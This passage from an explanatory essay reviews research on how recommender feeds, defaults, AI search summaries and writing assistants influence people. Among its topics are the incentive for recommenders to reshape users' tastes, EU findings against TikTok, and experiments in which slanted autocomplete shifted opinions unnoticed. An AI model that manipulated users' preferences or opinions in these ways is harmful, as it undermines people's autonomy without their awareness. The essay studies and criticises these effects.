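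A recommender system may not need to plan ahead to change a user's taste. Recommender systems show some videos as experiments, to find out what a user likes. Three experimental showings of B would raise her probability of watching it to 0.55. Even a system that considers only the next video would then choose B, having changed her taste by accident.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that training a recommender for long-run engagement gives it an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They proposed that designers use records of past behaviour to predict how a new system would change its users before deploying it. Designers could then penalise the system for moving people too far from the tastes they would otherwise have developed, much like the limit on total divergence in *Constructive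 Alignment*. In experiments with simulated users, recommenders trained with such a penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still produced engagement. These experiments show that the incentive exists and that a penalty can counter it in a model, but they don't measure how strongly real feeds change people.

The remedy depends on deciding which changes are acceptable, and later work suggests there is no simple way to do that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want. Every definition either permitted influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be useful. The two-video example has the same difficulty. Its numbers would be identical if type B were opera instead of pranks, but many people would then call the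 change an education.

### Whether real recommenders plan this way

Some deployed recommenders optimize for more than the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube system trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its choices to raise a total reward over time. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of TikTok, went further and used the method to shorten the time before users returned to its app. The proposal for Pinterest mentioned earlier has a similar aim.

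None of this work shows that a system gained viewers by changing their tastes. Retention could also improve because the system got better at finding videos that people already liked. To tell which happened, a company would have to measure tastes independently of viewing and compare users of the planning system with users of a simpler one. There is no public evidence that TikTok's feed selects videos to cultivate tastes that will increase later viewing. But the internal document that Smith reported shows that the company pursued retention and time spent, so it did intend people to watch more.

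### What surveys of viewers have found

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), the largest synthesis so far, combined 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. People who used it more tended to have poorer cognition, with a correlation of −0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one measure falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The links were strongest for attention (−0.38) and inhibitory control, the ability to resist impulses (−0.41). The link with mental health was weaker (−0.21). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so only about 14% of the differences in attention between people were statistically associated with their video use.

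Nguyen's team explained the pattern through habituation and sensitisation, according to *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health* (Dolan, 2025). Habituation means responding less to something after repeated exposure. Viewers who get used to fast, stimulating clips would therefore find slow tasks such as reading less rewarding. Sensitisation means responding more strongly after repeated exposure, in this case to the prospect of another quick reward. The theory is plausible, but the studies didn't follow people through either process.

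Headlines about nearly 100,000 people also overstate how much evidence there is on attention. Brown (2025) says in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain* that only 14 of the studies measured cognition and that all 14 took place in China. According to a summary by Silicon Canals, most of them asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing either. Only one study measured reasoning, and it found no link.

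The correlation with cognition also depends heavily on how the studies measured video use. It was −0.20 for time spent watching, −0.37 for scores on addiction scales, which measure loss of control and interference with daily life, and −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps. Brown argues that if watching wore down attention, the number of hours should matter most. She finds it unsurprising that people with poor self-control scroll compulsively.

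Her point about addiction scales is persuasive. A person who finds it hard to resist impulses will probably report both that she can't stop watching videos and that she has poor self-control. Scores on the two questionnaires would then correlate even if videos had no effect on self-control. A study in Ebster and colleagues' review supports the distinction between watching a lot and losing control. Among 249 middle-school pupils, putting off bedtime correlated at 0.53 with using TikTok against their own goals, but only at 0.28 with how much they used it.

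The argument about hours is weaker, because people are poor at estimating their screen time. Suppose true viewing time had a correlation of −0.35 with attention, and reported viewing time had a correlation of 0.6 with true viewing time. If the errors were random, researchers would observe a correlation of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, almost exactly what Nguyen's team found. The two inputs are invented, but they illustrate how a weak link with reported hours could hide a stronger link with actual hours. Brown is right that the meta-analysis doesn't show that short videos damage the brain, but it also doesn't show that they don't, as her headline claims.

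Ebster and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing 42 studies of people aged 25 or younger. Heavy viewers tended to be more inattentive and impulsive and to have poorer working memory. But 88% of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured each person only once, and none used records from phones or apps. The studies used 15 different questionnaires to measure problematic use, and their definitions of excessive viewing ranged from two hours a day to seven. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

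Measuring brain activity doesn't remove these problems. In one study of 29 Austrian students, those who said they watched for more than four hours a day had a smaller P300, an electrical response in the brain about 300 milliseconds after a rare or unexpected event. Researchers usually interpret a smaller P300 as a sign of less attention to the event. But the students estimated their own viewing time, and with only 14 heavy viewers and 15 lighter ones, a few unusual students could strongly affect the result. The study also doesn't show whether the difference existed before any of them installed the app.

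TikTok use could cause attention problems, attention problems could lead to more TikTok use, or both. A study of 563 Chinese students in the same review traced a path from inattention through boredom to problematic viewing. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, cite research on young children in which early screen use predicted later attention problems, and attention problems predicted more screen use. They deliberately searched for harms, so their review of more than 500 studies can't show how the harms compare with the benefits. About three quarters of those studies collected data at only one point in time.

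The effects might reach beyond the viewer. In a survey of 1,052 Chinese primary pupils, children's poor attention was linked slightly more strongly to their parents' heavy scrolling than to their own viewing. A parent absorbed in a feed may talk less with her child or interrupt their games more often. Inattentive parents may also have inattentive children for other reasons, including genetic ones, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

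### Experiments on cause

In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people a task in which they had to remember to respond to certain items later. Halfway through, some participants took a break with TikTok, while others used Twitter, watched YouTube or rested. Only the TikTok group became worse at carrying out their intentions. The result fits the common experience of opening an app and forgetting why one picked up the phone. But a lapse straight after watching does not show a lasting loss of ability.

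Tests over longer periods are rarer, and their results are less consistent. Lin and colleagues (2024), whom the meta-analysis cites, found in a survey that heavier viewers had poorer sustained attention. But in a long-term experiment, they found no significant change in attention after people watched short videos. Inattentive people being drawn to the feed could explain the difference. One null result can't rule out a small effect, or one that takes years to build up.

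Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, recruited 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned them to start immediately or after two weeks, and used those waiting as a comparison group. To measure sustained attention, a computer test had participants respond to a stream of gradually changing pictures but hold back when a rare type appeared. The block improved their sustained attention by about as much as scores on the test normally decline over ten years of ageing. It also improved mental health and well-being, and 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three.

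This is the best evidence that phones can affect attention in daily life, but it doesn't show that TikTok is the cause. The block removed news, email, games and maps along with video feeds. Participants spent more time meeting people, exercising and being outdoors, and the researchers found that these changes partly explained the benefits. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have tried harder on the test after giving up so much. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, so the average effect was probably smaller than it would have been with full compliance. If the improvement is real, it is reassuring, because an ability that recovers within two weeks was not destroyed. It may have been weakened by interruptions, poor sleep or lack of exercise.

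There is more direct evidence that people watch longer than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment in which they paid some people to reduce their social media use for a limited time. These people continued to use it less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if earlier use had formed a habit. Use also fell substantially when participants could limit their own future screen time, although nobody paid them to set a limit. People who were already using social media only as much as they wanted would have had little reason to do so. *Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but that figure depends on the paper's economic model and covers several older platforms as well as video.

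### Has attention declined in general?

If feeds had seriously weakened attention across whole populations, scores on attention tests should have started to fall. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) covers d2 test results from more than 21,000 people in 32 countries between 1990 and 2021. The Flynn effect is the long rise in IQ scores. The d2 test shows people rows of the letters d and p, and they cross out every d with two small marks as fast as they can. Adults' concentration scores rose moderately over the three decades. Children's overall scores did not clearly change, but children worked faster and made more errors.

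The adult result is hard to reconcile with a collapse of attention. It is less useful for judging TikTok's effect, because the app became available worldwide only in 2018, near the end of the data. The d2 test also takes only about five minutes, so a person could do well on it and still have lost the patience for a long novel. Children's faster and less careful work might be an early sign of a more impulsive style, but the researchers could not link it to any particular technology, and much of the period came before children had smartphones.

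*Kids These Days! Increasing delay of gratification ability over the past 50 years in children* (Protzko, 2020) combined results from the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait alone for two. Over about fifty years, children's waiting times increased by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation per decade. Before doing the analysis, Protzko asked 260 experts in child development to predict the result, and most expected a decline or no change. Their mistake is a reason to be cautious when adults say that children can no longer wait for anything. But most of these children also grew up before short-video feeds, and waiting for a marshmallow may not draw on the same skill as putting down a phone.

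These trends are averages, so they could hide harm to some people. Scores might also have risen even faster without phones. But the trends are evidence against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim, quoted by Brown, that the ability to pay attention is being destroyed worldwide. It seems more likely that most adults can still concentrate about as well as before, but that feeds give them fewer occasions and less reason to do it.

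### The European cases against TikTok

Regulators can act without proving that a feed has reduced anyone's attention span. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective measures against those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has accused TikTok of failing to do so.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the Commission, these features reward users with a constant supply of new content and put their brains into "autopilot mode", which may reduce self-control. It also says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often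 people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. The Commission considers TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It wants the company to gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt the recommender.

A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The scientific evidence for the "autopilot" claim is weaker than the Commission's wording suggests, because few studies can show cause. The Commission's criticism of the reminders is better supported, because a company can measure directly whether a reminder gets people to stop.

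The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. In the Commission's view, the harm comes from endless repetition of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos and chose to focus on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One example was the "what I eat in a day" trend, where a single video may be harmless but hundreds in a row could affect a teenager with an eating disorder. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

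The meta-analysis found no overall link between short videos and body image. This does not necessarily contradict the Commission, because an average over all viewers and all content would miss harm from a particular sequence of videos. Dolan describes an experiment by Hogg and Blackburn in which women felt worse about their bodies immediately after watching pro-anorexia content on TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) cites two Amnesty International studies in which the feed led children who engaged with mental-health videos to depressive and suicidal content. These findings concern mood and self-image, so they add little to the case about attention, but they show how a feed that responds to viewing time can lead vulnerable people to harmful content they never asked for.

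The changes the Commission wants would alter this loop. TikTok would have to stop relying on viewing time, give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, and make its controls easier to reach, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In the two-video example, the app would ask the user whether she wants prank clips instead of inferring it from how long she watched them. TikTok would then gain much less from holding her attention against her wishes. Part of the problem would remain, because after fifty prank clips she might sincerely say that she wants more.

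TikTok has tools meant to break up repetition, including a "not interested" button, an option to refresh the feed and a "dispersion" system that mixes in other subjects. The Commission says that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control.

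TikTok can hardly say that it never considered the risk, since it acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that recommendations can narrow what people see, that repeated viewing of permitted content can harm well-being, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use. Isola (2026) quotes the report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* and objects that TikTok supports its risk rating with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

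TikTok may have better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which said that the company withheld design changes meant to reduce repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with other users could show how the changes affected viewing, and perhaps well-being if TikTok measured it. The group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't prove that the feed caused his death, but the control group suggests that TikTok knew enough about the danger to test a remedy and, even if it never intended to harm anyone, chose which users received it.

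Both sets of findings are preliminary, as is a third from July 2026 on the protection of minors' accounts. The Commission had announced no final decision by early December 2026, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before it does. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Stokel-Walker applies this to ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum would be about $11 billion. Isola told him the process would probably take time because earlier cases had taken a year or more. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

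## Search summaries and suggested text as defaults

The next clip in a video feed is a default, and AI systems now supply defaults for reading and writing too. Google answers many searches with a written summary above the links, and writing assistants suggest the rest of a sentence while the user is still thinking about it. People can ignore both, but many don't, and research on simpler defaults, such as the wording of a tick box on a form, helps to explain why.

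### Why people keep a default

An organ donation form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors, or to tick it if they don't. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a well-known comparison in which sign-up rates were in the high nineties in countries where people were donors unless they objected, and far lower where they had to opt in. The comparison overstates how many people the default persuades, since a list of everyone who hasn't objected includes people who never thought about it.

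People keep defaults partly because leaving them takes effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. People also often read the default as advice from whoever designed the form, which is called implied endorsement, and defaults work less well when people distrust the designer. The third reason is endowment. People feel they already have the default option, so giving it up feels like a loss. Merely labelling a policy "the status quo" makes it more attractive.

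To compare these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each of several dozen experiments involved effort, endorsement and endowment. Defaults had larger effects in experiments with more endorsement or endowment, but effort made no measurable difference. That is surprising, though few of the experiments made it hard to opt out, so effort varied little between them. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), which covers many kinds of intervention, found the largest effects where researchers changed the effort a choice required. Effort therefore probably matters, at least when a choice requires enough of it.

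In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that a default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This is relevant to search summaries and suggested text because most people type a search or answer an email quickly.

### The dispute over how well defaults work

Researchers usually report these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants and found an average d of 0.68. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points. But the effects varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 were clearly positive, ten were inconclusive and two were negative.

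Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Critics objected that this literature suffers from publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results are published more often than studies without them. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate which results are missing.

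| Type of nudge | Average effect (d) before correction | After correction | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disputed the original conclusion in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and their corrected average effect was about zero. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) later analysed environmental behaviour in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, and they also found no evidence of an effect after adjusting for publication bias.

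The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published effects are positive, while the corrected models imply nearly as many negative true effects as positive ones, and therefore a large number of unpublished negative results. The same data would arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 in the model Maier and colleagues used, and 0.44 in the one Szaszi and colleagues used.

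Those last figures prove less than they seem to, because the average of only the positive effects will be above zero whenever effects vary at all. But Replication Index is right that an average near zero doesn't mean every nudge fails, and Maier and colleagues also say that some nudges may work. Their result for the category that includes defaults is inconclusive, with a range from no effect to a substantial one.

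Larger collections of studies haven't settled the matter. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that found an average effect of 0.27. One correction left that figure almost unchanged, and another reduced it to about zero. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice had the highest average effect, 0.40, though the difference from other types could be due to chance. Trials by two government nudge units raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, but that comparison left out true defaults.

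Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their data for missing studies, and the correction raised their estimate to 0.80. They advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. On balance, the evidence that defaults work is stronger than the evidence for most nudges, but 27 points is too much to expect from a new default.

### A simple model of a default

Suppose that a share s of people keep whatever the default is, and the rest choose option A with probability q. The share of people who end up with A is then:

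with B as the default: (1 − s) × q

with A as the default: s + (1 − s) × q

Making A the default raises its share by s. If s is 0.3 and q is 0.4, A's share is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% under the first default and 30% + 28% = 58% under the second. The gain doesn't depend on how popular A is. If only 10% of attentive people wanted A, the default would still raise its share by 30 points, from 7% to 37%.

If the people who keep the default have the same tastes as everyone else, 60% of them would have preferred B. In the model, this means that 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the population end up with something they would not have picked.

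*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gives a realistic value for s. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom searched mainly with Google, and offered one group $10 to make Microsoft's Bing their default for two days. Of the Google users in that group, 81% accepted. After the two days they received no further payment or instructions. Bing's share among those who had accepted was still 66% after one week and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy, and 38% said they preferred Bing. The researchers estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive to their default search engine. They also estimate that switching takes negligible effort, so these people mostly stayed because they never considered leaving.

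A default can also change q, as the 38% who came to prefer Bing show. When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% chose Bing. They offered to pay another group to use Bing for two weeks before choosing, and a third of those who accepted kept using it. That is about 19% of everyone offered payment, even if all those who refused would have stayed with Google.

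Suppose that living with A as the default raises q from 0.4 to 0.5. A's share rises to 30% + 35% = 65%. If the default later returns to B, A's share falls to 35% instead of the original 28%, because the inattentive people switch back to B but those who have learned to like A keep choosing it. A survey taken while A is the default can't separate these two groups, so it can't show whether the steering would last once the system is gone.

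Companies expect defaults to influence what people use. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android phones, according to a court ruling that Allcott and colleagues cite.

### What AI adds to a default

An ordinary default is the same for everyone and rarely changes. A language model can write a different one for each person, revise it after each response and present it many times a day. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung described an early version of this as a "hypernudge", meaning choice architecture that software continually adjusts to the individual, using data about that person and many others.

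Personal defaults can work better than a single default for everyone. In the model, a single default left 18% of people with an option they wouldn't have picked. If software guessed each person's preference correctly 80% of the time, only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% would be in that position. But a company could use the same data to identify the users least likely to notice a default that suits the company.

The effect of repeated defaults, unlike that of a single form, depends on whether the same people keep the default each time. If the same 30% always keep it, ten defaults a day steer those people ten times and leave everyone else alone. If instead each person keeps a default 30% of the time, when she is tired or in a hurry, the chance that she resists all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so almost everyone is steered a little every day. Allcott and colleagues found persistent inattention to a setting that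 people rarely see, but someone who would never change her browser settings may still reject a suggested sentence in her own email.

In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI system's answer after each judgment. When its answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time. They had already given their own answer before seeing the system's, whereas a search summary or a suggested sentence usually appears before the person has formed one.

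### AI summaries above search results

Google has always influenced what people read through the order of its links. In the experiment behind *An engine not a camera* (2024), rearranging the results changed what people clicked. Google's AI Overviews go further because users have to scroll past the summary, may take its position as Google's endorsement, and already have an answer before they start comparing results.

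Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. The researchers collected 68,879 different Google searches, ran each one again in April and found that 18% produced a summary.

| What the person did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
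| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Counting both kinds of link, people clicked on about 9% of visits to pages with a summary, 40% less often than on pages without one. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, so a lack of sources doesn't explain the difference.

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google doesn't show them at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word like "who" or "why", and for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of searches with one or two. People who ask a quick question may be less likely to open a page anyway. Suppose that quick questions lead to a click 5% of the time and other searches 17%, with or without a summary. If quick questions made up two thirds of the pages with summaries and one sixth of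 the pages without, the click rates would be 9% and 15%, as Pew found. These shares are invented, and it would be odd if a ready answer made no difference, but Pew's figures don't show how much of the gap the summaries caused.

The classification also has some error, since a search that produced a summary in April may not have produced one in March. Random errors would make the gap look smaller than it was.

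Google has long maintained that AI Overviews do not take clicks away from websites, according to Thubron's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Ask Studies' *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a July 2025 earnings call that the summaries were increasing searches by over 10% for the types of query that show them. This doesn't answer the complaint. If 100 searches used to produce 15 clicks, and 110 searches now produce clicks at a rate of 9%, the total falls to about 10. The click rate would have to stay at 13.6% or higher for the extra searches to make up the difference. Pichai's figure would be a good answer only if most of the gap Pew found came from the kind of question people asked.

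People who click less aren't necessarily worse informed. Someone who wants to know when a museum closes loses nothing by reading the answer at the top. The office worker who searched for parental leave could miss exceptions to the rules if a 67-word summary omits them. Pew didn't test what people learned or believed. The sources have changed little, with Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplying 15% of those in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. But software now compares the sources, and a reader who stops at the summary doesn't find out whether any of them disagreed.

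The browsing records also don't show whether people are losing the habit of opening links. To find out, Google could hide the summaries from a random group of regular users for a few months and measure how soon they went back to clicking. Online publishers blame the summaries for their falling traffic, and if some of them cut back or close, people who avoid AI summaries would also have fewer articles to read.

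### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A search summary offers a default answer to a question the user has asked, while a writing assistant can offer a default opinion to someone who only wanted help with a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant showed a continuation of her text in grey, which she could accept word by word with the tab key. One assisted group used a model with hidden instructions to argue that social media was good for society, and the other used a model with hidden instructions to argue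 that it was bad.

People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still moved towards the assistant's side. Few people let the assistant write everything, and on average they wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant and accepted about 12% whole.

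In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are small, but the task took about six minutes.

Most people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were slanted or had influenced them. Only 10% of those whose view the suggestions matched called them unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view they opposed. In the opposed group, only about 20% thought that the assistant had influenced them. Few people were trying to please the experimenters, because only 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

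The critical writers were more critical from their first sentence, which suggests that they weren't gradually persuaded by good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues propose that the act of writing partly shaped opinions, because people without firm views may infer what they think from what they have just written, even if software supplied half of it. The researchers couldn't confirm this, and some participants may simply have read a point they hadn't considered.

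Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on political questions such as the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should vote, some with biased AI suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale than people who saw none. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the effect held across political leanings, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than reading the same kind of argument in finished form did.

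That comparison supports the idea that people persuade themselves by writing. But Science News also reports that opinions shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and they can't have persuaded themselves by writing words they didn't use. Perhaps a suggestion that appears mid-sentence forces the writer to consider it in a way that an article doesn't. The result is more striking because people who accept nothing are probably hard to persuade, given that people in the earlier experiment who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text.

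The researchers tested a disclaimer like the ones chatbots carry, and Naaman told Scientific American that they had warned people about the bias both before and after the task, but "nothing helped". *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises similar research on other nudges, which found that disclosing them makes little difference to how well they work. A general warning doesn't identify which sentences to distrust, and most of these writers thought the sentences they saw were fair. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI system for help. That removes the default for the first draft, but it also gives up much of the convenience.

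### Whether the opinions stay changed

Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes in the same session as the writing task. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation could disappear by the next morning, or grow if the assistant offered the same slant every day. Only a trial lasting months, with another survey some weeks after people stopped using the assistant, could show which happens.

Evidence from other nudges is only a loose guide to how long a change in opinion lasts. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research on reports that tell households how much energy they use. After the reports stopped, their effect faded by 10 to 20% a year, which would leave between half and three quarters of it after three years. But saving energy can become a habit that the home triggers each day, or involve a new boiler that stays in place. An opinion about the death penalty has no such support, and people encounter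 arguments against it.

The experiments also used assistants researchers had made strongly one-sided. In the GPT-3 study, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, so their results don't measure the influence of the assistants people normally use. A real assistant might lean less, or lean in different directions on different subjects. It might also have a slant that its developers neither chose nor know about.

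If one popular assistant did consistently favor one side, small shifts could add up across millions of users. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That may be true in a very close race, but a changed answer on a five-point scale falls far short of a changed vote, and rival assistants with different slants would partly cancel out. The posts could still influence people who never used the assistant. Readers would see more arguments for one side under ordinary people's names, and would have no reason to suspect that software had suggested them.

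## Experiments on accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Experiments with biased writing assistants can show that AI influences people's opinions, but not that it leads them into error, because an opinion about the death penalty, for example, can't be marked wrong. Reasoning problems have correct answers, so researchers can count how often a chatbot improves people's judgment and how often it makes it worse. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one problem.

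The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but a quick check rules it out, as *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded problems of this kind, each with a tempting wrong answer.

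A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared next to each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half of the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Participants could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers.

### What happened in the three experiments

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot for just over half of the problems. They were far more accurate than the unaided group when the chatbot was right, and much less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, access to the chatbot raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%, but average confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%. Getting more wrong answers from the chatbot did not clearly reduce people's confidence.

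The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people. They could all use the chatbot on every problem except one, which served as the baseline, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People opened the chatbot for 50% of problems under the limit and 54% with no limit. The limit did not make them clearly more likely to follow wrong answers. When the chatbot was right, its regular users did better in 30 seconds than unaided people did with unlimited time. The paper reports no confidence results for this experiment.

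In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, but still followed more than half of them. The other participants rejected wrong answers 20% of the time. Across both groups, participants' confidence was 82% with the chatbot and 78% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

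| | Correct without chatbot | Correct when chatbot was right | Correct when chatbot was wrong | Followed wrong answer after opening chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
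| Experiment 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

*Only people who opened the chatbot at least twice, so the swings are larger than for all participants.

### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

Accounts of this research say people followed wrong answers either 80% or 73.2% of the time. The 80% comes from the first experiment. The 73.2%, reported in news coverage such as *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, combines all three experiments, including the people whom Shaw and Nave hurried or paid. In the combined data, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the problem in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

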